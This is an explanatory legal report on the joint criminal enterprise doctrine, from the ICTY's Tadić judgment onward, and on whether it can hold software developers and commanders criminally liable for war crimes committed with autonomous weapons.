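# Joint criminal enterprise and crimes committed with autonomous weapons

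## What joint criminal enterprise is and how the Tadić judgment defined it

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Suppose one kills civilians in an attack that the laws of war forbid. The weapon has no mind, so it cannot be guilty of a crime. Many people contributed to the attack, including the engineers who wrote the targeting software, the officials who approved the purchase and the commander who deployed the weapon. But perhaps none of them chose the victims or knew that the weapon would fire on them. Lawyers call it an accountability gap when an autonomous weapon causes unlawful harm and no court can hold anyone criminally responsible.

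The size of the gap depends on which modes of liability are available. A mode of liability is a legal rule on how a person must take part in a crime to be guilty of it, such as by firing the shot or ordering it. Under joint criminal enterprise (JCE), people who contribute to a shared criminal plan are guilty of the crimes it leads to, sometimes including crimes they never agreed on. Some legal scholars want to use JCE against the developers and commanders behind autonomous weapons. The doctrine took shape at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the UN Security Council set up in 1993. In 1999, the tribunal's appeal judges had to decide whether Duško Tadić was guilty of five murders that nobody could prove he had personally committed.

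### The killings at Jaskići

Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, belonged to an armed group in the Prijedor region of Bosnia during the campaign to drive out the region's non-Serb population. As the ICTY (1999) set out on appeal, Serb forces entered two nearby villages on 14 June 1992. At Sivci, they took the men to a camp and killed nobody. At Jaskići, Tadić and the others called people out of their houses, separated the men from the women and children, beat some of the men senseless on the road and led most of the men away. When the women could leave their houses, they found five men dead, four of them shot in the head.

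The Trial Chamber, which first heard the case, did not convict Tadić of these deaths. Its judges reasoned that killing might not have been part of the day's plan, since nobody had died at Sivci. A different armed group could have shot the five men, or one member of the force could have acted on his own initiative. The prosecutors appealed, accepting the chamber's findings of fact but arguing that the deaths were a natural and probable consequence of clearing villages by violence. The defence replied that the prosecution had to prove a plan to kill, not just a plan for ethnic cleansing by other means.

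The Appeals Chamber sided with the prosecutors on 15 July 1999. In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić* (1999), the five appeal judges noted that no witness had suggested a second armed group. They concluded that Tadić's group had killed the men, but there was no evidence that Tadić himself had killed any of them.

### From Article 7(1) to a common purpose

The judges began with the principle of personal culpability, under which nobody is criminally responsible for acts in which he did not engage or otherwise participate. Article 7(1) of the tribunal's Statute, its founding law, applies that principle to anyone who "planned, instigated, ordered, committed or otherwise aided and abetted" a crime. This list does not include common plans, but the judges read "committed" broadly, so that a person can commit a crime by taking part in a common criminal purpose that somebody else carries out.

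The judges defended this reading partly from the aim of the Statute. The Security Council had created the tribunal to try all those responsible for serious violations of the laws of war, and the UN Secretary-General's report on the Statute had referred to everyone who takes part in planning, preparing or executing them. The judges also argued from the nature of the crimes. Wartime atrocities are mostly committed by groups in which a few members kill and the rest make the killing possible, and the judges thought the two roles were often about equally grave morally. Punishing only the killers as perpetrators would ignore what the others did, and treating the others as mere helpers might understate their guilt. Fausto Pocar, a former president of the tribunal, adds in *Notes on Joint Criminal Enterprise before the International Criminal Tribunal* (2017) that, in practice, the most senior and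 most culpable people are often those against whom there is the least evidence of direct criminal conduct.

The Statute gave no elements for this kind of guilt, so the judges looked for them in customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them and believe them to be law. Their main evidence was a series of trials that British, American, Canadian and Italian courts held after the Second World War. They also cited two treaties that were not yet in force, a 1997 convention against terrorist bombings and the 1998 Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court. Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute covers people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose, either aiming to further the group's criminal activity or knowing that the group intends the crime.

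The major national legal systems were divided on crimes outside the plan. In Germany and the Netherlands, only the participant who went beyond the plan was responsible for the extra crime, while France, Italy, England, Canada and several other countries extended guilt to the whole group if the crime was foreseeable. The ICTY judges conceded that because of this division they could not treat national law as a source of the rule. They based the rule instead on the post-war cases and the treaties, but whether these establish a customary rule for crimes outside the plan is still disputed.

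### The elements and the three forms

All forms of JCE share three objective elements, the outward facts that the prosecution must prove:

- **Several persons.** They need no military, political or administrative structure. A mob is enough.
- **A common criminal purpose.** The plan must amount to or involve a crime under the Statute. It can arise on the spot, and judges may infer it from the way people act together.
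- **Participation by the accused.** This can mean carrying out part of the crime, or only assisting or contributing to the plan.

The forms differ in the mental element (mens rea), the intent, knowledge or awareness of risk that the law requires.

In the basic form, JCE I, every participant intends the crime. The judges' example was the Almelo trial of 1945, in which a British military court tried a group of German non-commissioned officers for executing a captured British airman and the Dutch civilian who had hidden him. At each execution one man fired, another gave the order and a third stayed by the car to keep people away. All had gone there knowing that the purpose was to kill, and the court convicted them all. It sentenced those who had fired or given orders to death and the others to fifteen years in prison.

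JCE II, the systemic form, is a variant that covers organised ill-treatment, as in camps. The accused must know of the system and intend to further it. At the Belsen trial, also before a British military court, the prosecution had to show that there was an organised system for ill-treating detainees, that the accused knew of it, and that the accused took some active part in enforcing it. Intent was rarely hard to prove there, because a senior post in the camp more or less implied it.

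JCE III, the extended form, covers a crime outside the plan that was nevertheless a natural and foreseeable consequence of carrying it out. This report calls that a further crime. On 13 December 1944 a German captain in Essen sent three captured British airmen off under escort. He ordered the escort, loudly enough for the waiting crowd to hear, not to interfere if civilians molested the airmen. The crowd beat the airmen through the streets and threw them off a bridge. One died in the fall, and people in the crowd shot, beat and kicked the other two to death. The court convicted the captain, the escort and three civilians, although the prosecution had not proved that any of the civilians fired a shot or struck a fatal blow. It acquitted two other civilians, one because he had struck early and not especially hard, the other because the prosecution had not proved that he joined in.

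Essen is a weaker precedent than it looks because no judge advocate, the legal adviser who summed up the law for such courts, sat in the case. The ICTY judges had to infer from the parties' arguments and the verdict that those who merely struck a blow were guilty because they could have foreseen the killing. An Italian judgment of 1947 is more explicit. Armed civilians had chased two escaped prisoners of war to recapture them. One of the pursuers fired without meaning to kill, and a prisoner died of the wound. Italy's Court of Cassation upheld manslaughter convictions for the whole group, reasoning that people who hunt fugitives with guns can predict that one of them may shoot.

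The Appeals Chamber drew a two-part test from such cases. First, the accused must intend to take part in the group's criminal purpose and to further it. If so, the accused is responsible for a further crime only if it was foreseeable that a member of the group might commit it and the accused willingly took that risk. Negligence is not enough. The judges called the required state of mind *dolus eventualis*, or advertent recklessness, which means foreseeing that a crime may result, accepting that risk and going ahead.

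Tadić met the test. The common purpose in Prijedor was to rid the region of non-Serbs by inhumane acts, and he furthered it by rounding up and beating the men of Jaskići. The judges found that killings often accompanied the expulsions, that Tadić knew this, and that he took part anyway, though they did not find that the plan was to kill all non-Serb men. For the five deaths, they therefore convicted him of wilful killing as a grave breach of the Geneva Conventions, murder as a violation of the laws of war, and murder as a crime against humanity.

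The first layer of the test can decide a case by itself. In 2011 a Trial Chamber convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina over a plan to permanently remove the Serb population of the Krajina region, and added convictions under JCE III for other crimes committed along the way. In 2012 a majority of the Appeals Chamber held that the evidence did not prove the plan. *JCE 3*, from the case-law database of the IRMCT, the UN body that took over the tribunal's remaining work, shows that the JCE III convictions were also reversed, because the other crimes could not be a consequence of a common purpose that had not been proved. Pocar dissented.

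### What later judgments added

*Tadić* left the required degree of risk unclear. The judges wrote of results that were "most likely" in one passage and of crimes that "might be perpetrated" in another. Radovan Karadžić, the wartime leader of the Bosnian Serbs, argued that the accused must foresee that the further crime will probably happen. The Appeals Chamber rejected this stricter reading in 2009 and held that awareness that the crime is possible is enough, provided the possibility is "sufficiently substantial as to be foreseeable", which rules out remote scenarios. The IRMCT judges kept to this standard in Karadžić's final appeal in 2019, even though the United Kingdom's Supreme Court had by then abandoned a similar rule in English law.

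This low threshold has some limits. Judges must assess foreseeability for each accused based on the information that person had, so one participant may be guilty of a further crime when another is not. Under a 2008 ruling, it is also not enough that the accused created the conditions that made the crime possible.

The IRMCT's *Joint criminal enterprise* collects rulings that require a participant to have made a significant contribution. The contribution need not be substantial, necessary for the crime to occur, or criminal in itself. Having only performed routine duties is no excuse, and the participant need not have been physically present at the scene.

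Some defendants have nevertheless fallen short of a significant contribution. Milan Milutinović, the president of Serbia during the Kosovo conflict, attended two leadership meetings on security operations, gave two morale-boosting speeches to the police and generally showed loyalty to Slobodan Milošević. In reasoning reproduced by the online legal service Case Matrix Network, the Trial Chamber found that this was not a significant contribution, especially as he had no authority over the forces committing the crimes.

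A person can further a common purpose only once it exists. The Yugoslav general Nebojša Pavković had helped to arm Serb civilians and disarm Kosovo Albanians in 1998, but the trial judges had established a common purpose only from 24 March 1999. The Appeals Chamber therefore refused to count the earlier acts. Conduct that begins before the common purpose exists can count if it continues once the purpose is in place.

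The largest extension of joint criminal enterprise (JCE) covers crimes physically committed by people outside the enterprise. Radoslav Brđanin headed the crisis staff, a governing body, of a Serb-run region of Bosnia in 1992. His trial judges had assumed that the people who physically committed the crimes must belong to the enterprise, and that he must have had an understanding with them. The ICTY's *Summary of Appeals Chamber Judgement for Radoslav Brđanin* (2007) reports that the Appeals Chamber reversed both points. Members can be held responsible for an outsider's crime if the prosecution can attribute it to at least one member, and if that member acted in accordance with the common plan when using the outsider. The judgment also confirmed that an enterprise can be far larger than one municipality. The judges did not enter new JCE convictions against Brđanin because both sides had conducted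 the trial under the old rule, and they thought it would be unfair to him.

Under the later rulings in the IRMCT's *Responsibility for crimes committed by non-members of the JCE*, members can be responsible for an outsider's crime even if the outsider did not share their intent or know that the enterprise existed, and even if no member ordered the crime. But the crime must have a real link to the enterprise. Two incidents in the case of Milan Martić, a leader of the Croatian Serbs, illustrate this requirement. In the village of Cerovljani, armed Serbs burnt ten houses, but their only link to the enterprise was that the Yugoslav army had given them weapons. The Appeals Chamber found this too tenuous and overturned that part of the conviction. It upheld the conviction for Lipovača, where paramilitaries killed seven civilians, because the army had warned villagers that these units would follow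 it, and the men wore army-style uniforms and were known as "Martić's troops".

### How JCE differs from the other modes

Planning, instigating and ordering are modes of liability for people who design a particular crime, prompt it or instruct someone to commit it. The IRMCT's *Legal basis for JCE* includes a 2009 ruling on how these modes differ from JCE. Someone who orders a crime need only be aware of a substantial likelihood that it will be committed, and none of these modes requires a group with a shared purpose.

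Aiding and abetting is the form of liability closest to JCE. It means giving help or encouragement that has a substantial effect on a particular crime, knowing that it assists that crime. No plan is necessary, and the perpetrator may not know of the help. JCE requires a smaller contribution but a stronger form of intent, and its participants count as having committed the crime, whereas an aider and abettor is an accessory to someone else's. The substantial-effect test can be demanding. The ICTY judges overturned Brđanin's conviction for aiding and abetting torture in the camps because nothing showed that the camp staff knew of his attitude towards the camps.

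Command responsibility punishes a failure to act. Under Article 7(3) of the Statute, which Human Rights Watch's *Command Responsibility* sets out, superiors are guilty if they knew or had reason to know that subordinates were about to commit crimes or had done so, and failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or punish the perpetrators. The prosecution must prove a relationship of superior and subordinate. According to a ruling that Case Matrix Network quotes, it need not prove that the failure caused the crime. A commander can therefore be guilty without sharing any criminal purpose, while JCE also applies to people who command nobody, like the civilians on the bridge at Essen.

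## The case for using it against developers and commanders

A commander who uses an autonomous weapon to kill civilians is guilty in the ordinary way, because the weapon is only a tool. An operator also commits a war crime, that of indiscriminate attack, by knowingly releasing a weapon that cannot tell civilians from fighters in a place where the two are mixed. Winter (2021), in *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons*, accepts that these cases are easy and examines the liability of the people who wrote the code.

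Winter's reason is that an autonomous weapon acts on its programming once it is on the battlefield, so soldiers and commanders no longer make many of the decisions they used to make. Programmers mainly make them instead, and he thinks criminal responsibility should shift with those decisions.

### Why the other modes miss programmers

Direct perpetration would cover a programmer who deliberately or recklessly wrote code that made a weapon break the laws of war. Winter expects this to be rare because programmers have little to gain from it, could lose their jobs or liberty, and usually work in teams where colleagues would notice.

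Indirect perpetration means committing a crime through another person, who may be innocent. It would fit a programmer who secretly corrupts a weapon and leaves an unsuspecting soldier to use it. The soldier's ignorance would not protect the programmer, which matters because no operator can know millions of lines of code. But indirect perpetration also requires deliberate sabotage, and Winter sees no more motive for it here.

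Winter rejects aiding and abetting, although it looks more promising because a supplier may assist a crime without wanting it. He reasons that the *Tadić* judges described an aider's acts as "specifically directed" to assist a particular crime, and developers rarely work towards one. His conclusion holds even if substantial help and knowledge are enough, because a developer who finished the code years before an attack will seldom know which crime it will assist.

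### The basic form remains open

That leaves joint criminal enterprise, and Winter thinks only its extended form, JCE III, is suitable. He sets JCE II aside because software developers do not help to run camps. He sets JCE I aside partly because he mistakenly believes that the ICTY's appeal judges rejected it in 2006, in the case of Milomir Stakić, who had headed the crisis staff in Prijedor.

Stakić's trial judges had declined to use JCE, although the prosecutors had pleaded it, and convicted him under a different theory, "co-perpetratorship". *Just Convict Everyone!* (Badar, 2006) explains that this theory required an agreement or silent consent to reach a common goal, coordinated cooperation, and joint control over the criminal conduct. Each partner had to be able to ruin the plan by refusing to do his part. The ICTY Appeals Chamber held that the theory had no basis in customary international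 law and replaced it with JCE. It then found Stakić responsible under JCE I for persecution, deportation and forcible transfer, and under JCE III for murder and extermination.

JCE I requires a person to contribute to the plan and to intend the crime, but it does not require joint control. Winter's objection that almost no programmer has joint control over a weapon in the field therefore does not apply to it. He quotes the passage that rejects co-perpetratorship as though it concerned JCE I, and he treats the three requirements that Badar lists as the test for JCE I.

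JCE I can therefore be used against a developer who shares a criminal plan. Winter also objects that many programmers do not share the aims of the armed forces they supply, or even know that armed forces will use their work. That objection still holds, so there are probably few such developers. But JCE III also requires an intention to further a criminal plan, so anyone guilty under it will normally also be guilty under JCE I of the crimes that the group intended and carried out.

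### Winter's five criteria

Winter draws five criteria for JCE III from the *Stakić* appeal: there was a common criminal purpose, a further crime was committed outside it, that crime was foreseeable, the accused was aware of the risk, and the accused acted to further the purpose.

A plan to commit almost any war crime meets the first criterion, but a lawful plan that goes wrong does not. The plans in the Yugoslav and Rwandan cases usually concerned ethnic cleansing, but Winter sees nothing in the law that limits the doctrine to such plans. Building an autonomous weapon is not a criminal purpose. States must check whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful, but no general rule forbids them to develop one.

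The accused must also belong to the group that has the plan. Winter considers this a low bar, because the tribunals required no formal structure and the Rwanda tribunal accepted that participants might never have met. He divides developers into three classes:

- **Military programmers** wear a uniform and obey a chain of command, and he counts them as members.
- **Defence contractors** may count, depending on how often and in how much detail they communicate with the military. His clearest case is an employee of the arms company BAE Systems on secondment to the British defence ministry.
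- **Commercial developers** will rarely count, since their general-purpose software may end up in countries with which they have no connection.

This sorting is less helpful than it looks, because a programmer can belong to an army without belonging to a criminal plan. Winter himself says that military programmers' shared purpose will probably be to prepare for a conflict with enemy forces, which can be lawful.

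The further crime can be of any kind. A plan to plunder, for example, might escalate into the shelling of an undefended village. With autonomous weapons, Winter mostly expects breaches of distinction, which forbids attacks on civilians, and proportionality, which forbids attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians compared with the expected military gain. To convict the developer, the prosecution must first prove that somebody else, usually the person who deployed the weapon, committed the crime with the required mental element.

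Winter describes the next two criteria as a double lock. A reasonable person in the accused's position must have been able to foresee the further crime, and the accused must actually have been aware of the risk. Foreseeability is difficult to prove against developers because they often write software for future conflicts, before any criminal plan exists. Winter would therefore add new presumptions to the law. Courts would presume that military programmers foresaw violations. They would presume that commercial developers did not, unless the prosecution showed otherwise, and would presume nothing about contractors, whose knowledge varies too much. The presumption about military programmers would make the prosecution's task considerably easier, since judges now assess foreseeability for each accused separately.

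Winter uses the convoy killings in *Stakić* to argue that a developer need not foresee an autonomous weapon's exact mistake to be liable. This is a reply to developers who might say that nobody can foresee what such a weapon will do. The crisis staff in Prijedor had set up a platoon that included men with criminal records and others recently released from jail, and used it to escort convoys of unprotected civilians. The trial judges held that anyone who did this accepted a reasonable likelihood that the civilians would come to serious harm or die. They did not require Stakić to foresee which civilians would die or how.

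Winter also suggests that machine learning could make weapons more predictable than soldiers. He points to AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, which won 99.8% of its games against rival programs and had a conservative style. This is weak evidence because Go has fixed rules and a board both players can see, while people on a battlefield hide, surrender and get hurt. The convoy argument is much better, and it works even for an erratic weapon if the developer knows it is erratic.

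Winter argues that whether a developer was actually aware of the risk depends on what they worked on. Non-critical functions, such as navigation, fuel monitoring and communications, cannot kill or injure anyone. The people who program them will seldom be aware that a crime may follow, so Winter expects many prosecutions of them to fail. Awareness is easier to show for functions that can kill or injure, which Winter calls critical. A programmer who teaches a weapon to recognise enemy uniforms will learn how the recognition fails. Winter compares this to a farming system that can misidentify a weed because a beetle has eaten part of the leaf. A programmer who automates estimates of civilian harm will know that they depend on incomplete data about weapons and targets, a limitation that the US military acknowledges. Winter was writing about the technology of 2021. As recognition improves, developers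 will know of fewer defects, and prosecutors will find awareness harder to prove.

Winter reports Badar's objection to the low threshold for awareness under JCE III. A participant need only be aware of a risk, while an aider and abettor must know the perpetrator's state of mind and so, Badar argues, may be easier to acquit. Winter replies that aiding and abetting is the more serious charge and should have the stricter test, but the ICTY ranked them the other way round, treating JCE participants as perpetrators and aiders as accessories. Winter's argument about weak enforcement is better. When he wrote, the International Criminal Court had only ten convictions, and he thought the law was failing civilians more often than defendants.

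The last criterion is that the accused furthered the plan. It is no defence that writing code is lawful. A leader's approving silence can count as a significant contribution. Most developers, however, are easy to replace, and Winter would require a positive contribution from them.

Proving it is harder. Hundreds or thousands of people may work on a complex piece of software, in different companies and countries and sometimes for unrelated purposes. This is a version of the "many hands" problem, which the political scientist Dennis Thompson described in 1980. He argued that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it can be almost impossible to say who is responsible for the result.

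Winter proposes two remedies. Autonomous weapons would carry recorders like an aircraft's black box, an idea he takes from Gary Marchant and colleagues, and states and companies would keep registers of everyone who worked on the software and what each person did. He doubts that states would adopt these measures individually but thinks they might do so together. The recorders could help investigators reconstruct what the weapon did, and investigators could use the registers to identify who wrote the part that failed. Prosecutors would still need other evidence, such as messages or witnesses, that this person knew of a criminal plan.

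### Does JCE III allow strict liability?

Winter's test spares developers who did not foresee the crime. *A Taste of Armageddon* (Williams and Westlake, 2025) proposes a much harsher rule, which would make developers strictly liable if a lethal autonomous weapon commits a war crime. Williams and Westlake prefer this to relying on a total ban, which they think is unlikely because the technology is widely accessible and benefits those who deploy it. Strict liability comes mainly from tort law, which covers compensation for civil wrongs. In criminal law, it allows a court to convict without proof of intent, knowledge, recklessness or negligence for at least one element of the crime. Although the proposal names developers as the people who would be liable, the paper also presents it as a way to reach "those who design and deploy" the weapons, which would include commanders.

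Swart (2023) had already argued for strict liability in *Constructing Electronic Liability for International Crimes*, as part of a framework for machines that operate without human intervention.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, read Williams and Westlake as basing their proposal on JCE III. On this reading, anyone who takes part in a collective system, such as an AI-assisted military infrastructure, would be criminally responsible for the results regardless of intent. Scharf and Bazzy correctly reply that JCE III still requires a mental element. Someone can work on a military AI system for years without intending to further a criminal plan or being aware that a crime may follow. A court could not derive strict liability from JCE III, so lawmakers would have to create it as a new rule.

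Scharf and Bazzy misdescribe the mental element, however. They write that the further crime must be "reasonably foreseeable" and call this "a negligence standard", but their own footnote cites the passage in *Tadić* on advertent recklessness, and the judges in that case expressly ruled out negligence. The mistake is easy to make because Winter's double lock does require that a reasonable person would have foreseen the crime, but it also requires that the accused actually foresaw it.

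A programmer who delivers recognition software after reading test results showing that it mistakes civilians for fighters is reckless, and so has the awareness that JCE III requires. Someone who never tests the software on images of civilians or considers how it would classify them may be negligent, but lacks that awareness. Even a reckless programmer is not guilty under JCE III without also intending to further a criminal plan.

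### An expulsion with armed drones

In a hypothetical case, two commanders plan during a war to expel the people of a town, as part of a wider attack on civilians in the region. They intend to use armed autonomous drones to frighten the residents into leaving, and the drones are to fire only on people whom the software identifies as fighters. An engineer who knows of the plan and supports it writes the recognition software. She finds in testing that it mistakes one civilian in ten for a fighter. She tells the first commander, who accepts the risk and launches the drones. The second commander launches no drones, but his troops close the roads so that nobody can return. Most of the residents flee, and the drones kill forty civilians.

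Suppose the town has 5,000 civilians and 100 fighters, and the drones scan everybody once. With an error rate of one in ten, the software will mark about 500 civilians as fighters. It can correctly mark at most 100 people, so at least five out of every six people it marks will be civilians.

Lavender, a system that recommends targets to the Israeli military, is a rough parallel. Scharf and Bazzy report that it came into wide use in Gaza once it identified targets correctly 90% of the time. But people decide whether to act on its recommendations, so it is not an autonomous weapon. The 10% error rate also appears to be a share of the people it marked, not of the whole civilian population.

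JCE I covers the expulsion in the invented case. The ICTY found Stakić responsible under JCE I for crimes including forcible transfer, and here the commanders and the engineer all intend that crime. The engineer need not go near the town, because assistance counts as participation and the drones could not pick targets without her software. But she must have worked on the software, or helped in some other way, once the plan existed.

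The second commander contributed by closing the roads. If he had agreed to the plan and done nothing more, the prosecution would have had to argue that his silent approval as a leader was a significant contribution.

The killings fall under JCE III because the plan was to drive people out, not to kill them. The prosecution must begin with the first commander's own crime. He did not want civilians to die, but he knew that the drones would probably kill some and accepted this. In *Stakić*, the trial judges treated such advertent recklessness as sufficient intent even for extermination, which is killing on a massive scale. A court that followed them could convict the first commander of murder as a direct perpetrator.

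The engineer did not launch the drones, but the deaths were a foreseeable result of using armed drones to drive civilians from their homes. In *Tadić*, the ICTY judges illustrated JCE III with a similar case, in which a group expels people at gunpoint and someone shoots one of them. The engineer knew the error rate and delivered the software anyway. Like Stakić with his convoys, she helped expose civilians to a danger she knew about. She is therefore guilty of the killings as well as the expulsion.

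The second commander's liability for the killings depends on what he knew. If he knew that armed drones would be choosing whom to shoot in streets full of civilians, he could see that deaths were a real possibility, even if he had never heard of the error rate, and he took that risk when he closed the roads. If the first commander had instead told him that the drones were unarmed and would only broadcast warnings, a court might find that he was not aware of any substantial risk of killings and convict him of the expulsion alone.

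## The case that the doctrine does not fit

The drone case is easy for a prosecutor because the engineer knew of a plan to expel civilians and supported it. Most people who build weapons are not part of any such plan. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, considers this a major obstacle to using JCE against them. He also doubts that a killing by a machine is a crime that JCE III can attribute to anyone. Other critics object that nobody can foresee what an autonomous weapon will do, or that the doctrine punishes people for more than they did.

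### Is there a criminal plan?

Winter does not follow his own rule that the plan must be criminal from the start. His examples of a common purpose include preparing to engage enemy forces, invading another state, and carrying out a "targeted killing", a strike on a chosen individual. A targeted killing can be lawful if the target is an enemy fighter and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. An invasion may well be illegal, but the ICTY's Statute did not list it as a crime, so an invasion alone could not have been the criminal plan.

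Coco adds that developers, officers and operators may know very different things. An engineer who worked on the recognition software may know nothing about the operation, and the commander may know little about how the software works. It is hard to prove that the two shared a plan, especially if the engineer finished work months or years before anyone deployed the weapon.

The timing of the programmer's work raises a further difficulty. A war crime must take place in the context of an armed conflict and be associated with it, but programmers will probably have designed the weapon before the conflict began. Rethinking SLIC, a blog on international criminal law, takes this point from the legal scholars Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack (2014). Gaeta (2024) likewise concludes in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* that the programmer of a weapon that fails cannot in principle be responsible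 for war crimes.

This objection works against a programmer charged as the direct perpetrator, but is weaker against one charged under JCE. In a JCE case the war crime is the attack itself, which happens during the conflict, and the programmer answers for contributing to it. Coco notes that an aider and abettor's contribution may be remote from the crime in time, and there is no obvious reason to treat JCE differently. The bigger obstacle is the rule the ICTY applied to Pavković, that a contribution counts only once the common purpose exists. Under that rule, a developer who delivered software two years before anybody thought of expelling a town has not contributed to the expulsion, but would contribute by retraining the software for the commanders while the expulsion is under way.

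A plan to use a particular weapon can also be criminal even if the war is not. Coco imagines a general who sends an autonomous weapon into a city although he knows it has previously misidentified civilians as fighters. The weapon misidentifies a school as an enemy compound and kills dozens of children and teachers. In a second version, a data analyst hides the system's false positives, a software engineer overrides its safeguards and the general authorises the strike. Coco would treat all three as joint perpetrators under the International Criminal Court's rules, because each made an essential contribution to a plan that was virtually certain to end in a crime.

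A court applying JCE could find a common criminal purpose there too. But the killings would then be part of the plan and fall under JCE I, so the prosecution would have to prove that all three intended them. Coco reports a proposal to infer intent when a user is practically certain of the unlawful result. An error rate that made civilian deaths merely possible would not be enough.

Messages between developers and commanders may therefore matter more than the code, because prosecutors need to know where the participants meant to use the weapon and how they expected it to behave there. Gaeta cites the legal scholar William Boothby for the point that a weapon unable to tell civilians from military targets is not inherently unlawful if its users intend to deploy it only where there are no civilians. So whether a test report is incriminating could depend on the plan.

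### Did a person commit the further crime?

JCE III holds people liable for someone else's crime. Coco is therefore not convinced that it can apply if the conduct is entirely attributable to a machine, which has no legal personality, or if nobody had the mental element that the unplanned crime requires.

Gaeta explains well how the machine fits into the war crime of attacking civilians. The crime consists of an act, directing an attack, and a circumstance, that the people attacked are civilians. Whoever uses the weapon performs the act, even if an algorithm finds and selects the target. If the weapon malfunctions and hits civilians instead of soldiers, the circumstance is also present. The malfunction makes no difference to this part of the crime, just as it makes no difference that a conventional shell landed in the wrong place.

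Gaeta finds a civilian parallel in the first American prosecution for vehicular homicide involving a car that was driving itself. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in a suburb of Los Angeles and killed two people in another car. A court convicted the driver. The parallel is imperfect because Tesla requires drivers to supervise Autopilot, while an autonomous weapon can work without supervision. Like Gaeta, Coco regards an AI system as an instrument, and would treat a person who uses one to commit a crime as a direct perpetrator.

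Coco's point about the mental element is harder to answer. The person who launched the weapon must have had the state of mind that the crime requires, and courts differ on what that is. In convicting Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the ICTY held that recklessness about whether the victims were civilians was enough. The International Criminal Court (ICC) generally requires intent and knowledge. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reports that the ICC reaffirmed in *Katanga* that recklessness is not enough. Coco's general, who knew about the earlier mistakes, could therefore be guilty under the ICTY's standard but not the ICC's.

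If nobody was even reckless, nobody has committed a crime for which others could share liability. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, warned that autonomous weapons might sink a cruise ship, destroy a village or shoot down a passenger jet without any individual acting intentionally or recklessly. JCE III would not make anyone liable in such a case. Winter writes at one point that a violation "by accident" would satisfy his requirement of a further crime, but a true accident cannot meet his own condition that the commander had the required mental element.

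A prosecutor might try to avoid this problem with the rule from Brđanin's case, which holds members of the enterprise responsible for crimes by outsiders whom they use. If members can use a militia that knows nothing of their plan, perhaps they can use a drone too. But the rulings that the IRMCT collects refer to "persons used" by members. Coco resists a similar reading of the International Criminal Court's rule on committing a crime through another person, because an AI system is not a person.

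Extending the doctrine to treat a drone as a person would also achieve nothing, because a machine commits no crime that could be attributed to the members. If the human user was reckless, the user's crime can already be attributed to them under the ICTY's standard. Without that recklessness, the required state of mind is missing, and calling the drone a person would not supply it.

### Can anyone foresee what the weapon will do?

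The legal scholar Neha Jain, whom Winter quotes, thinks that uncertainty about how an autonomous weapon will behave is the main barrier to accountability, and that this uncertainty is a deliberate part of the design. A weapon that keeps learning in the field is the hardest case. Rethinking SLIC gives the example of one that learns a wrong cue and starts to mistake civilians for fighters. Coco expects some developers and commanders to argue that they could not have known how the system would behave.

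Justice in Conflict points out that even developers often cannot fully explain an advanced system's output. According to Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026), this opacity makes it harder to find the cause of a failure and possibly harder to prevent the next one.

But people can foresee errors that they cannot explain. An engineer may know that her software mistakes one civilian in ten for a fighter without knowing why. In *Who Is to Blame for Autonomous Weapons Systems' Misdoings?*, a 2019 chapter by Amoroso and Giordano, Daniele Amoroso objects that users of autonomous weapons can often only estimate probabilities. That is a serious problem for a charge that requires knowledge that the crime will happen, but much less of a problem under JCE III, which only requires awareness of a sufficiently substantial possibility.

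Two of the tribunal's rulings also help prosecutors. In 2015 the Appeals Chamber held that the foreseeability standard has no express time frame, so a crime need not follow soon after the developer's work. In 2016 it held that Stojan Župljanin, a Bosnian Serb police chief, did not have to foresee which group would commit the further crime.

Foreseeability requires more than a general sense that war is dangerous and software fails. In 2014 the judges considered whether two senior Serbian officials could have foreseen sexual assaults in Kosovo. They accepted that widespread violence against civilians encourages many kinds of crime, but required proof that each man could foresee a substantial possibility of sexual violence.

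In 2021, Winter used AlphaGo to suggest that trained systems might be more predictable than soldiers, and noted that nobody had yet deployed an offensive autonomous weapon. In 2024, Gaeta counted some loitering munitions as offensive autonomous weapons. These are drones that search an area for a target and then crash into it, and armed forces have used them in many recent conflicts.

The reliability of autonomous weapons is hard to judge even from actual use. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, calls it "a fraught exercise" to credit or blame these weapons for their accuracy, because they operate alongside people, other weapons and software that supports human decisions. A drone might recognise vehicles almost perfectly and still destroy a bus because an intelligence database lists it as a troop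 carrier. AlphaGo's win rate is therefore weak evidence of how often a whole targeting process goes wrong.

Gaeta's footnotes contain two more reasons to doubt the comparison with soldiers. One is that AI systems can fail when conditions differ from those in their training data. Philip Koopman told a US congressional subcommittee in 2023 that the AI in driverless cars was good at what it had been taught and "bad at surprises". The other is that identical weapons share flaws. Soldiers tend to make different mistakes, but Paul Scharre warned in 2016 that a fault in one system is likely to exist in every copy, so a whole fleet could make the same mistake.

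When drones share a flaw, later crimes are easier to foresee. Once one drone has fired on farmers carrying tools, a developer who has read the incident report can foresee that another may do the same. A court would need such reports, test results from conditions like those of the operation, and proof that the accused knew of both.

### Guilt by association

A conviction may be unjust even if the prosecution proves every element. Amoroso calls JCE III "very close to a criterion of 'guilt by association'". A participant can be convicted without physically taking part in the crime or doing anything unlawful in itself. Amoroso also points out that the laws of war do not forbid merely accepting a risk of civilian casualties. Commanders accept that risk in many lawful attacks.

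Winter replies that the accused must not only accept the risk but also share a criminal purpose and act to further it. Similarly, the ICTY's judges justified the low threshold because the accused already intends to further a criminal purpose. This answers Amoroso as long as courts require a criminal plan. If preparing to engage enemy forces were enough, Amoroso would be right, because a programmer could be guilty of killings for doing a lawful job while knowing the risk.

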